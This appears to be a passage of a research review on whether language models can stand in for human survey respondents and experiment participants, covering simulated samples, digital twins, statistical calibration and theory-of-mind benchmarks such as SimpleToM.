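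Vivalt's questions are not a random sample of the questions a policymaker might ask. She started with 14,103 and dropped most of them because she couldn't match them to a unique number in the eventual paper. She also chose studies with detailed plans, and forecasts tended to be better when the plan was longer, though this varied between models. This fits Cheng and Cotterell's argument, since a longer plan supplies more of the context, but researchers who write long plans may also run more predictable experiments.

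Simulated participants have improved too. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) used an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. About half of them saw an AI system's verdict beside each headline, such as "Unverified" or "Somewhat Accurate". For each rating, Hoq and Weninger gave three models the headline, any verdict, and the participant's politics and other available details, and asked them to supply the rating.

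Among people, seeing the verdicts accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in ratings that other factors in the analysis left unexplained, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and 17% for Llama 3.2, a very small model with 3 billion parameters. Yet judged only by correlations, Llama would have seemed a passable substitute for people. When Hoq and Weninger looked at how much ratings changed for each headline, political group and verdict, Llama's changes correlated with people's at 0.72 and GPT-5.2's at 0.86. GPT-5.2 also came close to the human gap between headlines that suited a participant's side and headlines that suited the other side, while Llama showed no gap.

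Newer models can also underestimate how much people change. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play the participants in a climate experiment with 4,003 Americans, some of whom had learned that 79% of their compatriots think people should try to fight global warming. Learning this raised the real participants' estimates of what others believe and do about the climate by 0.351 SD, but raised the simulated participants' estimates by only 0.065 SD, about a fifth as much. All five models that answered these questions underestimated this change. Neither the real nor the simulated participants became much more willing to speak up about the climate themselves, so Sonnet would have seemed very accurate if the researchers had compared only that outcome.

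Their second study was about group discussion. Five people each know different facts bearing on a decision, and they choose well only if they share those facts. Adding an AI facilitator brought out 2.9 more facts in real groups, but only 1.02 more when Sonnet played all five members. Sonnet groups without a facilitator already mentioned an average of 27.24 of the 30 facts, so there wasn't room for an improvement of 2.9. This made them a poor test of whether a facilitator gets people to share more.

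### Manners and opinions

Predicting what people think is a different task from predicting what will change their minds. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) created 555 situations by combining 37 kinds of behaviour, such as belching, flirting and doing a jigsaw puzzle, with 15 settings, such as a bus, a job interview and a church. 555 American participants each rated 50 situations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for every situation.

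GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the average ratings. Strimling and colleagues then measured how far each participant's ratings were from the group's averages. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to those averages than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. Participants could give only whole numbers, and when the researchers rounded GPT-4.5's estimates in the same way, the estimates were still closer than the ratings of 553 participants.

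The comparison is uneven because GPT-4.5 was trying to predict the average rating, while the participants were giving their own ratings. Suppose half of a group rates eating on a bus 8 and the other half rates it 4. The average is 6, so a model that answers 6 is exactly right and every participant is 2 points off, even though they may all know that opinion is evenly split.

Strimling and colleagues reply that people who call something inappropriate are reporting what they take the shared rule to be, as well as their own taste, so each rating is an estimate of a common standard. This is plausible, at least for fighting in an elevator, but less convincing for kissing at the movies, where people presumably also consult their own preferences. A fairer comparison would have asked the participants to guess the average too. Still, the result shows that a model can describe American manners more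 accurately than a single American's ratings do.

Later models did nearly as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates were closer to the averages than those of 98.7% of participants, compared with 97.8% for GPT-5 and 96.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. As with the library's letters, a model can match the pattern without matching the numbers. GPT-5's estimates followed the pattern of human ratings slightly better than GPT-4.5's, accounting for 91% of the variation, but they were typically further from the averages.

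Some of GPT-4.5's mistakes were odd. It rated reading in church as much less acceptable than people did (2.73 versus 6.43), and drinking water at a job interview as more acceptable (7.85 versus 5.39). Its largest error was on waving to a friend in one's own room, which it rated 3.02 and people rated 7.72.

Strimling and colleagues suggest that such errors may reflect a lack of direct experience. Reporting bias could also explain the error about reading in church. Most reading there is of hymns and prayers, which people rarely write about. They are more likely to mention someone reading a thriller at a funeral. Unclear wording may also have contributed, since it isn't obvious where the friend is in the scenario about waving from your room. Models from different companies tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging their answers would not remove them.

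The Pew Research Center tested more recent models on political opinions. It gave GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 detailed profiles of real members of its survey panel and had the models answer a January 2026 survey as those people. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the questions on which a model's overall results were off by 5 percentage points or less on average, including approval of President Trump, concern about housing costs and whether federal immigration officers may cover their faces. But *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated samples tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

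A model can estimate a country's overall opinion fairly accurately while badly misjudging the groups within it. Suppose half of voters are rural and half are urban, and 70% of rural voters and 40% of urban voters support a policy, so overall support is 55%. If a model gives each simulated voter the most likely answer for their group, every rural voter will support the policy and every urban voter will oppose it. Its estimate of overall support will be 50%, only 5 points too low, but it will show a gap of 100 points between rural and urban voters when the true gap is 30.

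### Outside American surveys

The archive in the *Nature* study consists of text-based surveys of Americans. Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested the model on 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many treatments at once, with 606 effects in total. These included field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life. The correlations were lower than for the archive, but pooled expert forecasts did only about as well as the model, so part of the reason is that these results are hard for anyone to predict. Even within the American surveys, Bickley notes that accuracy was somewhat higher for white and Republican samples.

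Another group of researchers had GPT-4 predict the results of 276 field experiments from leading economics journals by choosing among possible outcomes. It was right 78% of the time. *Simulating Public Opinion*, which summarises this work but puts the number of experiments at 319, adds that GPT-4 did worse on studies about gender and studies done outside the West. The original researchers found that GPT-4 had difficulty with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The 78% is hard to interpret because GPT-4 may have been trained on some of these papers. Journals also prefer experiments that worked, so always guessing that the treatment had the intended effect might score well too.

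In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, simulate every participant in an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. The experiment tested 11 ways of encouraging concern about the climate and measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and actual pro-environmental action.

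On average, the simulated answers were 24 to 26 points out of 100 away from the real person's, almost as close as simple regressions fitted to human answers, which were 23 to 24 points away. But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions' estimates. When Li and Ji showed the models examples of how similar people had answered, individual answers became more accurate, but errors about treatment effects grew in eight out of nine cases. Claude 3 Haiku's error about the effect on action rose from 8.4 points to 44.2.

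The errors were largest for action. Belief in climate change and action on it had a correlation of only 0.11 among the real participants. Among the simulated ones it reached 0.39, and 0.75 when the prompt asked the model to reason from people's values to their actions. Li and Ji also rewrote three of the messages to reverse their argument. The predicted effects on beliefs and policy support generally moved in the right direction, but the predicted effects on action moved in inconsistent directions. This is consistent with the worry that text contains more of what people say about their behaviour than of the behaviour itself. But the three models were already old and weak when the paper appeared, and newer models forecast behaviour from a written plan for many of Vivalt's questions, such as whether a shopper buys something. Nobody has yet repeated Li and Ji's comparison on models like Astra.

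The largest gap is in experiments that don't consist of text. In the *Nature* study, GPT-4 could read the same messages as the participants. But if a psychologist has a stranger drop his shopping to see who helps, a text-only model has to rely on a description. Whoever writes it chooses which details to include, and might mention the shopping but leave out the stranger's expression. Current models can look at photographs, which would help with some experiments, but a photograph wouldn't convey how it feels to be the only other person in the street.

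### When simulated answers count as evidence

Suppose a company simulates 10,000 customers and 62% of them like its new packaging. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses what would justify the company in believing that the same share of its real customers would like it.

Many researchers check that a model reproduces some known human results, then trust it on related questions where they have no human data. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation. For instance, if a model behaves like people in one trust game, researchers use it in place of people to study trust in general. But agreement with the known results can't rule out a systematic error on the related questions.

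Cui, Li and Zhou used models to simulate 156 psychology and management experiments, and the models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If one model had both rates, a significant result in its simulation would be almost useless for predicting whether people would show the effect.

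Hullman and colleagues think simulations like these are still useful for exploratory research, such as finding a confusing instruction or choosing the most promising of twenty messages to test on people. If the simulation is wrong, the researcher has wasted an experiment but hasn't misled anyone.

For firm conclusions they recommend statistical calibration, which uses a small human sample to correct a large simulated one. Van Loon and Kanopka, in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, likewise propose using predictions to supplement human data instead of replacing it. In its simplest form,

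estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) for the people actually surveyed

The company might survey 200 real customers and also have the model predict what each of them will say. Suppose the model predicts that 60% will say they like the packaging, but only 52% do. The model's prediction is 8 points too high, so the company corrects its 62% estimate to 54%. This works however biased the model is, provided that the 200 are a random sample of the customers the company wants to know about, and that it questions real and simulated customers in the same way. The method doesn't work for people nobody can survey, such as voters in 1930, although some researchers have proposed simulating such people.

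The method can't create information that the predictions don't contain. If ρ is the correlation between the model's predictions and individual people's answers, then even with unlimited free predictions, combined in the best possible way, *n* human participants are worth

*n* / (1 − ρ²)

participants without a model. With a correlation of 0.5, a survey of 1,000 people becomes as precise as one of 1,333. With 0.3 it is worth about 1,099, which may not repay the trouble. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, improved predictions for unseen studies by training models on individual answers from 210 earlier experiments. The correlation in this formula is across individuals, so the 0.81 from the *Nature* study, which is across experiments, says nothing about how many participants a researcher could save.

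## Can a model predict one particular person?

The number of real participants a simulation can replace depends on how well the model tells one person from another, and a model can get averages right without doing that. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question and 80 say yes. A model that guesses "yes" for everyone is right 80% of the time but doesn't distinguish between any of them. Another model guesses "no" for 20 people, 10 of whom did say no. It also scores 80%, because it is wrong about 10 people who said yes and 10 who said no, but it correctly identifies half of the people who said no.

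The two models differ in their correlation across people on the same question, which is 0.375 for the model that found some dissenters. Researchers count it as zero for the model that always guesses "yes", since its guesses don't vary.

Correlations can mislead too, if researchers calculate them across questions instead of across people. Nearly everyone likes holidays more than dental appointments, so a model that predicts the average rating of each for everyone will correlate highly with almost any individual's answers, even though it can't predict which of two people dislikes dental appointments more.

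### A thousand interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. It followed a script that sociologists had written for another project, beginning with the participant's life story, and added its own follow-up questions. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also filled in a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave GPT-4o the whole interview transcript and told it to answer as that person.

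GPT-4o chose the participant's survey answer 68.85% of the time, while participants repeated their own first answer 81.25% of the time. The often-quoted claim that the simulations are 85% as accurate as the people comes from dividing the first figure by the second. This scaling is reasonable because nobody can predict an answer that someone picks more or less at random, but it also raises the score of a guess that uses no information about the person.

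Park and colleagues revised the analysis in November 2026, using Claude Opus 5.5 and dropping 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap each method closes between always guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 0% |
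| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own answers, two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% |

Always guessing the most common answer would score about 75% on the same scale as the 85% result. So the interview adds less than it would seem from the 85% alone, but the model still learns a good deal about individuals from it, and almost nothing from demographics.

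When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each two-hour interview transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. Opus sometimes finds the answer in the transcript, since participants directly answer about one survey question in ten during the interview. For about four in ten more, their comments give some basis for inferring the answer. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

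Interviews also help a model predict personality. The questionnaire measures the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) on a scale from 1 to 5. Guessing the sample's average score for everyone gives a typical error of 0.65, and so does simulating people from their demographics. The error falls to 0.57 when the model has the interview, and to 0.47 when it has both the interview and survey answers. People's own scores shift by 0.30 in two weeks.

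The simulations did worse on economic games, such as one in which a player decides how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, they missed people's choices by 0.27 to 0.29, depending on the information Opus had about each person, while guessing the average choice missed by 0.28. The original GPT-4o simulations reflected which games bring out generosity, but hardly at all which people are generous. The correlation of 0.66 that made them seem accurate was across games for each person. Across people within each game, the correlation averaged only 0.09.

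The revision also corrects errors in the first version, including an inflated correlation between simulated and real effects in five experiments. The correct figure for GPT-4o is 0.68, not 0.98. Three of the researchers, including Park, have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, though they designed and first analysed the study before founding it.

### Twins that answer like everybody else

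*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues at Columbia University, 2025) tested digital twins, simulated participants built from data on real people, by comparing their answers with those people's own. The 1,784 people had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. GPT-4.1 was given each person's answers and then responded as that person in 19 new preregistered studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job.

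Peng and colleagues defined accuracy as one minus the error divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83.

| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers had an accuracy of 0.629, so 0.748 is only 0.119 better than chance. A correlation of 0.197 means that the twins accounted for about 4% of the differences between people. The correlation was above zero even when GPT-4.1 was given no information about the participant, because some participants saw different versions of a question. The researchers also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 set to answer less randomly.

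In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) compared simulated people with an even simpler baseline, the average answer that other participants gave to the same question. They used four public datasets, including Columbia's, and the average was more accurate than the language model in all of them, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The average is impractical for a new survey because someone has to collect real answers first. But the result shows that a simulation can score well while adding little information about the individual. Of 52 papers that had used simulated people, only six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions, and none of those six reported a comparison with the average answer.

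To isolate what the models know about individuals, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the person's answer and the prediction:

*d* = person's answer − average answer

*d̂* = predicted answer − average answer

They then squared the correlation between *d* and *d̂*, which gave between 1.8% and 10.8% in the four datasets, and 4.4% in Columbia's. When they shuffled the Columbia predictions among participants, the Columbia figure fell below 0.04%. So the twins contained a little information about the specific people they represented.

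In one of the datasets, about 2,000 people had answered some of the same questions twice, typically four weeks apart, which makes it possible to separate stable differences between people from noise. Of the variation in how people differed from the average, 38.8% was noise that changed between the two occasions. Another 6.4% came from some people giving generally higher or lower answers than others. The remaining 54.8% was stable but specific to the question, as when someone gives freely to charity but resents tipping. The model, GPT-4.1-mini, captured about a tenth of this question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58%.

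### Too much alike

Simulated people also vary less than real ones. In the Columbia study, the twins' answers were less spread out than the participants' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 answered nearly 300 questions in place of Pew's panel members. The percentages giving each answer were off by an average of 12 points, so the close matches mentioned earlier were not typical.

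The twins agreed with each other far too often, although Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) lists variety as one of their attractions, since each one answers independently and two similar people can give different answers. According to Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of the twins said China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of Americans. No twin said that "honest" describes President Trump very well, though at least one American in ten did.

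Twins that answer independently can still give identical answers if each gives its most likely one, as in the example of rural and urban voters. Drawing the answers at random avoids this but makes the twins less accurate about individuals. If every resident of a town has a 60% chance of supporting a new bypass, twins that each say "yes" with 60% probability will reproduce the town's split. But they will be right about only 52% of residents, compared with 60% if they all said "yes".

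Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, tested eleven models and found that changes which improved predictions about individuals sometimes made the overall distribution of answers less accurate. Ahn and colleagues found the reverse in a version of GPT-4.1 with extra training on the participants' earlier answers. The spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but it captured less than half as much of what was specific to each person.

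But choosing the likeliest answer for each person can't explain all the errors on Pew's questions. The twins predicted that 77% of Americans would say Canada's influence was getting weaker, but only 23% did. Opus must have been wrong about which answer was likeliest for many of these people.

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010 on twelve promotions for instant noodles. Several models predicted fairly well which brand people would choose under each promotion, but they did worse on how many packs people would buy. The purchases simulated by the closest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have to change by an average of 1.47 packs to match the real distribution. Using the real purchases from all twelve promotions combined as the prediction for each one reduces that average to 0.64 packs. Asking the models to reason before answering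 made their distributions less realistic.

Simulated people are also too consistent in their politics. Among Park and colleagues' participants, attitudes had an average correlation of 0.26 with political ideology. When Opus 5.5 simulated them from demographics alone, the average was 0.57. Adding their interview and survey answers lowered it to 0.38, which still leaves too few liberals with some conservative opinions.

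A simulated member of a group may also sound like an outsider's idea of one. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this with 3,200 people and 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. The study then compared the models' answers with both sets to see which they resembled more.

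The researchers made 24 comparisons per identity on questions about what life is like as a member of the group, using four models and six measures of similarity. The models sounded significantly more like outsiders than like members in 23 of the comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", something a sighted person might expect them to talk about.

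The proposed explanation is that writers rarely state their own identity, so a phrase like "a blind person" often comes from someone else's description. Using a name associated with a group, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the group's label helped, presumably because text more often includes its author's name than a label for the author's identity.

They also argue that models flatten groups because training rewards the more likely text. That isn't quite right for pretraining. If 70% of people continue a sentence one way, the −ln *p* penalty is lowest on average when the model gives that continuation a probability of 0.7, so a perfect predictor would preserve the variety. The flattening must come from imperfect learning, later training or how people use the model's probabilities.

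The models in that study date from 2023, but newer ones can still fall back on stereotypes. When Opus 5.5 had only a participant's short description of herself, its answers leaned 15.6 points towards its prediction from her demographics alone. When it had the interview and survey answers, its answers matched hers more often than they matched the demographic prediction, by 3.6 points.

### Why more detail helps so little

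In the dataset where people answered twice, 61.2% of the variation around the average was stable, but GPT-4.1-mini's predictions accounted for only 5.3%. Inconsistent answers limit how well any model can do, but this one was far below that limit, so inconsistency isn't the main reason for the poor predictions.

Lack of relevant information explains more. GPT-4.1-mini captured question-specific differences that accounted for 13.4% of the variation on ten questions about support for government policies, but only 0.4% on 29 questions about other subjects, even though people's answers to those were nearly as stable. The model's information about each person included party and ideology, which are obviously relevant to policy views but may not help predict a consumer's choice between two products.

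This may be why Park and colleagues' simulations did better than Columbia's. For survey questions, Opus was given the person's answers to everything else in the same survey, including related questions, whereas the Columbia twins were tested on new studies, on subjects from luxury goods to algorithms that screen job applicants. Wang and colleagues' 2026 tests of eleven models fit this explanation. In three surveys, the most informative fifth of the facts about a person carried about half of the predictive information, so most of a long profile can add little to the prediction.

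Adding detail to a description may sometimes make a model's predictions worse. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, gave models increasingly detailed descriptions of imaginary people. In one model, the average distance between the internal representations of different characters fell from 14.38 with only age and gender to 5.90 with the fullest descriptions. In marketing tests, models were 50.7% accurate with expert-written customer profiles and 61.8% accurate with only age and gender. But those profiles describe types of customer, and much of their detail may be false of the people whose behaviour the models had to predict. True details about real people slightly improved the Columbia twins.

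Cheng and Cotterell's argument implies that a long interview should help more than a better model, and Park and colleagues' figures support this. GPT-4o was right about 56% of the time when given a person's demographics and 69% when given the interview. Opus 5.5, a much newer model, reached only 60% with demographics, on a slightly smaller set of questions.

Models also fail to use some of the information they are given. The Columbia twins' answers were closer to those of twins built from demographics alone than to the real person's, which suggests that the other 500 answers had little effect. Ahn and colleagues then fitted a simple statistical formula to the same records, and it accounted for 9.0% of the variation around the average, about twice as much as GPT-4.1. The comparison favored the formula, which could learn from other participants' answers how each fact related to the question,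 while GPT-4.1 had to infer this from general knowledge.

Newer models make better use of the interviews. In a test on 50 of Park's participants, GPT-6.1 Sol was 5 points more accurate than GPT-4o given the same transcripts and instructions, and it matched Opus 5.5. Opus predicted personality as well as a smaller model trained on other participants' interviews, surveys and trait scores, which suggests that Opus was already using most of what the transcripts reveal about personality.

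Models still struggle to predict what people do with money, and giving them interviews or surveys hasn't helped. Simulated players choose options closer to the one that earns the most than real people do. Similarly, the Columbia twins answered factual questions almost perfectly when the real participants didn't. The twins also failed to reproduce some well-known human quirks. For example, people tend to stick with whichever option is preselected. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a famous version of the experiment but not in a new one, probably because the model was trained on text about the famous one.

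Park and colleagues think interviews may show what people value but not how they act when money or their reputation is at stake. They suggest adding records of behaviour, such as what someone does on a computer all day.

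## Can a model work out what someone believes, and use it?

An interview can show a model what someone is usually like, but what they do in a particular situation also depends on what they know. A careful shopper will still buy sour milk if the carton looks fine. To predict this, a model needs theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend and use that to understand their behaviour.

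### The Sally-Anne test

Psychologists test children for theory of mind with stories like the one about Anna's keys. In the best-known version, the Sally-Anne test, Anne moves Sally's marble from a basket to a box while Sally is out, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Children learn to answer "in the basket" between the ages of four and six, according to Keller and Eisenmann (2026) in *Understanding Large Language Models*.

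The test works only because Sally is wrong about where the marble is. If Anne had left it in the basket, a child who ignored Sally's beliefs would still answer correctly. It also helps that most five-year-olds have never heard the story, whereas a language model has probably been trained on hundreds of papers about it.

### Early passes and failures

The psychologist Michal Kosinski tried to avoid this problem by having a research assistant who didn't know his hypothesis write forty new false-belief stories. GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do.

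Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, showed that small changes to such stories could break a model's performance. In one classic test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she expects chocolate. GPT-3.5 got this right. Ullman then made the bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she expected chocolate. He concluded that these models probably didn't have theory of mind.

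Later work by Pi and colleagues, which Keller and Eisenmann also describe, suggests that many of the models' errors on Ullman's stories came from not working out that a person can see into a transparent bag. When the researchers stated this outright, many of the errors disappeared. So the models often misunderstood how transparent bags work rather than how beliefs work, which is roughly the mistake Bender and Koller would expect from a program that had only read about bags.

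Strachan and colleagues gave models and people a large set of published tests. GPT-4 did as well as people on false beliefs, and better on irony and other remarks that aren't meant literally. But it had probably read many of these tests during training. When another group wrote new questions from scratch, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people on every kind of task, though still much better than chance. Having seen the published tests may therefore have raised GPT-4's scores, but it can't account for all of its ability. According to Cuzzolin's survey of the field in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (2026), most researchers remained unconvinced.

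### One understanding or many habits?

Newer models pass the basic test easily. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested models for the "curse of knowledge", people's difficulty setting aside what they know when they predict what a less informed person will do. Models read a story in which someone moves an object behind a character's back, then gave the probability that the character would look in each container. GPT-5 put nearly 100% on the container that matched the character's belief, whether or not the story revealed the object's true location. GPT-4o put 43% on that container when the story didn't reveal the location and, oddly, about 77% when it did.

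A model could pass tests like these with separate habits, one for tests about marbles and another for tests about popcorn. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue that a real theory of mind applies one set of principles to every situation, both to predict actions from beliefs and to infer beliefs from actions.

In their test, a man called Jason stands beside a closed box, and a covered basket is about fifty steps away on the far side of the room. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The researchers told GPT-4o what the containers held, what Jason thought they held and which fruit he liked, then asked which one he would open. They tried all 243 combinations. GPT-4o's predictions most closely matched those of a rule that combines beliefs, tastes and effort. Under that rule, Jason crosses the room only if he thinks the box contains nothing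 but fruit he dislikes.

A second set of puzzles replaced the fruit with films. Jason is at a festival where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or a mixture. Every fruit puzzle has a film puzzle with the same logic, so someone applying a single theory should answer both alike. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings was only 0.48. When it had to infer Jason's beliefs and preferences from his choice, its conclusions about his beliefs agreed fairly well across settings (0.78), but its conclusions about his preferences hardly agreed at all (0.18).

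GPT-4o was also inconsistent within each setting. The researchers told it what Jason had done and asked what he must believe or like. When they put its answer into a new puzzle and asked what Jason would do, it didn't always predict the original action.

The two settings aren't perfectly equivalent. Many people would walk fifty steps for an orange but wouldn't wait an hour and a half for a love story, so GPT-4o could reasonably make some different predictions about where Jason goes. Its conclusions about his tastes, and its inconsistency within a single setting, are harder to excuse on those grounds. Muchovej and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024, and took its predictions from its next-word probabilities, so it had no chance to reason first. They expected other models to behave similarly.

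Many current models reason in writing before they answer, but it isn't clear how much this helps. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better on theory-of-mind tests than non-reasoning counterparts. Making OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reason for longer lowered their scores. On one test of what characters think about each other's thoughts, DeepSeek-R1 scored much higher when the researchers removed the list of possible answers, which suggests that it had been reasoning about the list as well as the story.

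*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) takes the more favourable view in its title, and its experiments used established psychological tests and new variations on them. The two papers may not conflict, since reasoning could help a model notice that a bag is transparent without helping it solve a long puzzle about who told whom what.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

Psychologists also distinguish explicit theory of mind, which is stating what someone believes, from applied theory of mind, which is using that belief to predict or judge what they do. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, built a test that measures both with the same stories. In one of them, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps inside, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model has to answer three questions:

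- Does Mary know about the mould? (explicit)
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (applied)
- She paid for them. Was that reasonable? (applied)

Language models wrote 3,600 such stories, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all approved. Each story is two sentences long and leaves out words like "sees" and "thinks", so a model has to infer, for example, that nobody can see through a Pringles can.

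Anyone who answers the first question correctly should find the other two easy, and people were more consistent than models across all three. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the 21 models Gu and colleagues tested.

| Model | What the person knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
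| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and GPT-4o's 15.3% can't be the result of guessing. It faulted people like Mary more than eight times out of ten, as if they knew the fact given in the first sentence of the story. The wording of the question doesn't seem to be the reason, because GPT-4o and two other models still scored below 30% when Gu and colleagues tried several alternatives.

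Asking GPT-4o to think step by step shows how it goes wrong. In one story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o reasoned that the toolbox contains a dangerous snake, that the neighbour would care about safety, and that he would therefore keep his distance and call animal control. It never considered how he could know about the snake. (The right answer is that he will offer to help carry it.)

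Newer models in the table don't do steadily better. GPT-5, from August 2025, is the most recent, but it scored well below o1-preview, which is almost a year older, on both applied questions. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for two later models on 891 of the SimpleToM questions. Across all three question types combined, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 49.7% correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 67.0%.

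These later scores are weak evidence about the best current models. Luna and Flash had to reply with only an option's label. The choice of questions or the instructions also evidently affects scores a great deal, since the same version of GPT-3.5 averaged 24.4% in Gu and colleagues' test and scored 55.2% in this one.

Chung and colleagues also found that confidence is a poor predictor of these mistakes. They tested Jev, a program that chooses among fixed options and gives a probability for each. Of the answers to which Jev gave a probability of at least 90%, 34.9% were wrong on SimpleToM, compared with 1.8% on a different theory-of-mind test.

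### Missing ability or unused knowledge?

The gap can be even larger in small models. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that Llama-3.1-8B recognised what the characters in SimpleToM knew 99.4% of the time but predicted what they would do only 28.9% of the time. Its overall score was 51.5%, which looks like the work of a model that guesses, although it was nearly perfect on one type of question and much worse than guessing on another. (Gu and colleagues had measured the same model at 88.1% and 38.5%, so the exact size of the gap depends on how researchers run the test.)

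Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations. The model may be unable to do some of the reasoning that leads from "Mary doesn't know" to "Mary will pay", in which case developers need a better model. Or it may be able to do that reasoning but not do it unless something prompts it to, in which case they may only need better instructions.

A simple way to investigate is to repeat the question about whether Mary knows of the mould, along with the model's own answer, before asking what she will do. This reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%. In Gu and colleagues' tests, stronger models started higher and gained nearly as much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9% at predicting behaviour, and from 24.9% to 84.1% at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable. The reminder contained only what Claude had just worked out, so most of its errors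 must have come from not using what it knew.

But with the reminder, the model doesn't have to work out which fact matters, and that is a large part of the skill. General advice to think step by step raised GPT-4o's accuracy on behaviour questions only from 49.5% to 62.8%, and didn't help Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger version of Llama-3.1-8B, at all. When Gu and colleagues added a hint to consider what each person is and isn't aware of, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all scored between 87% and 93%. With both the hint and the reminder, each model averaged between 94% and 97% across all three types of question.

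Researchers can write such a hint because they know what their test is about. Someone asking an assistant how a colleague will react to an email usually doesn't know which of the colleague's beliefs the assistant will overlook, so he can't supply the hint.

Some results on small models look more like a lack of ability. Saxena and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B solved questions from related stories as examples. Its accuracy on questions about behaviour rose to 66.0%, but its accuracy on whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the examples had simply led it to use what it knew about Mary, both figures should have risen.

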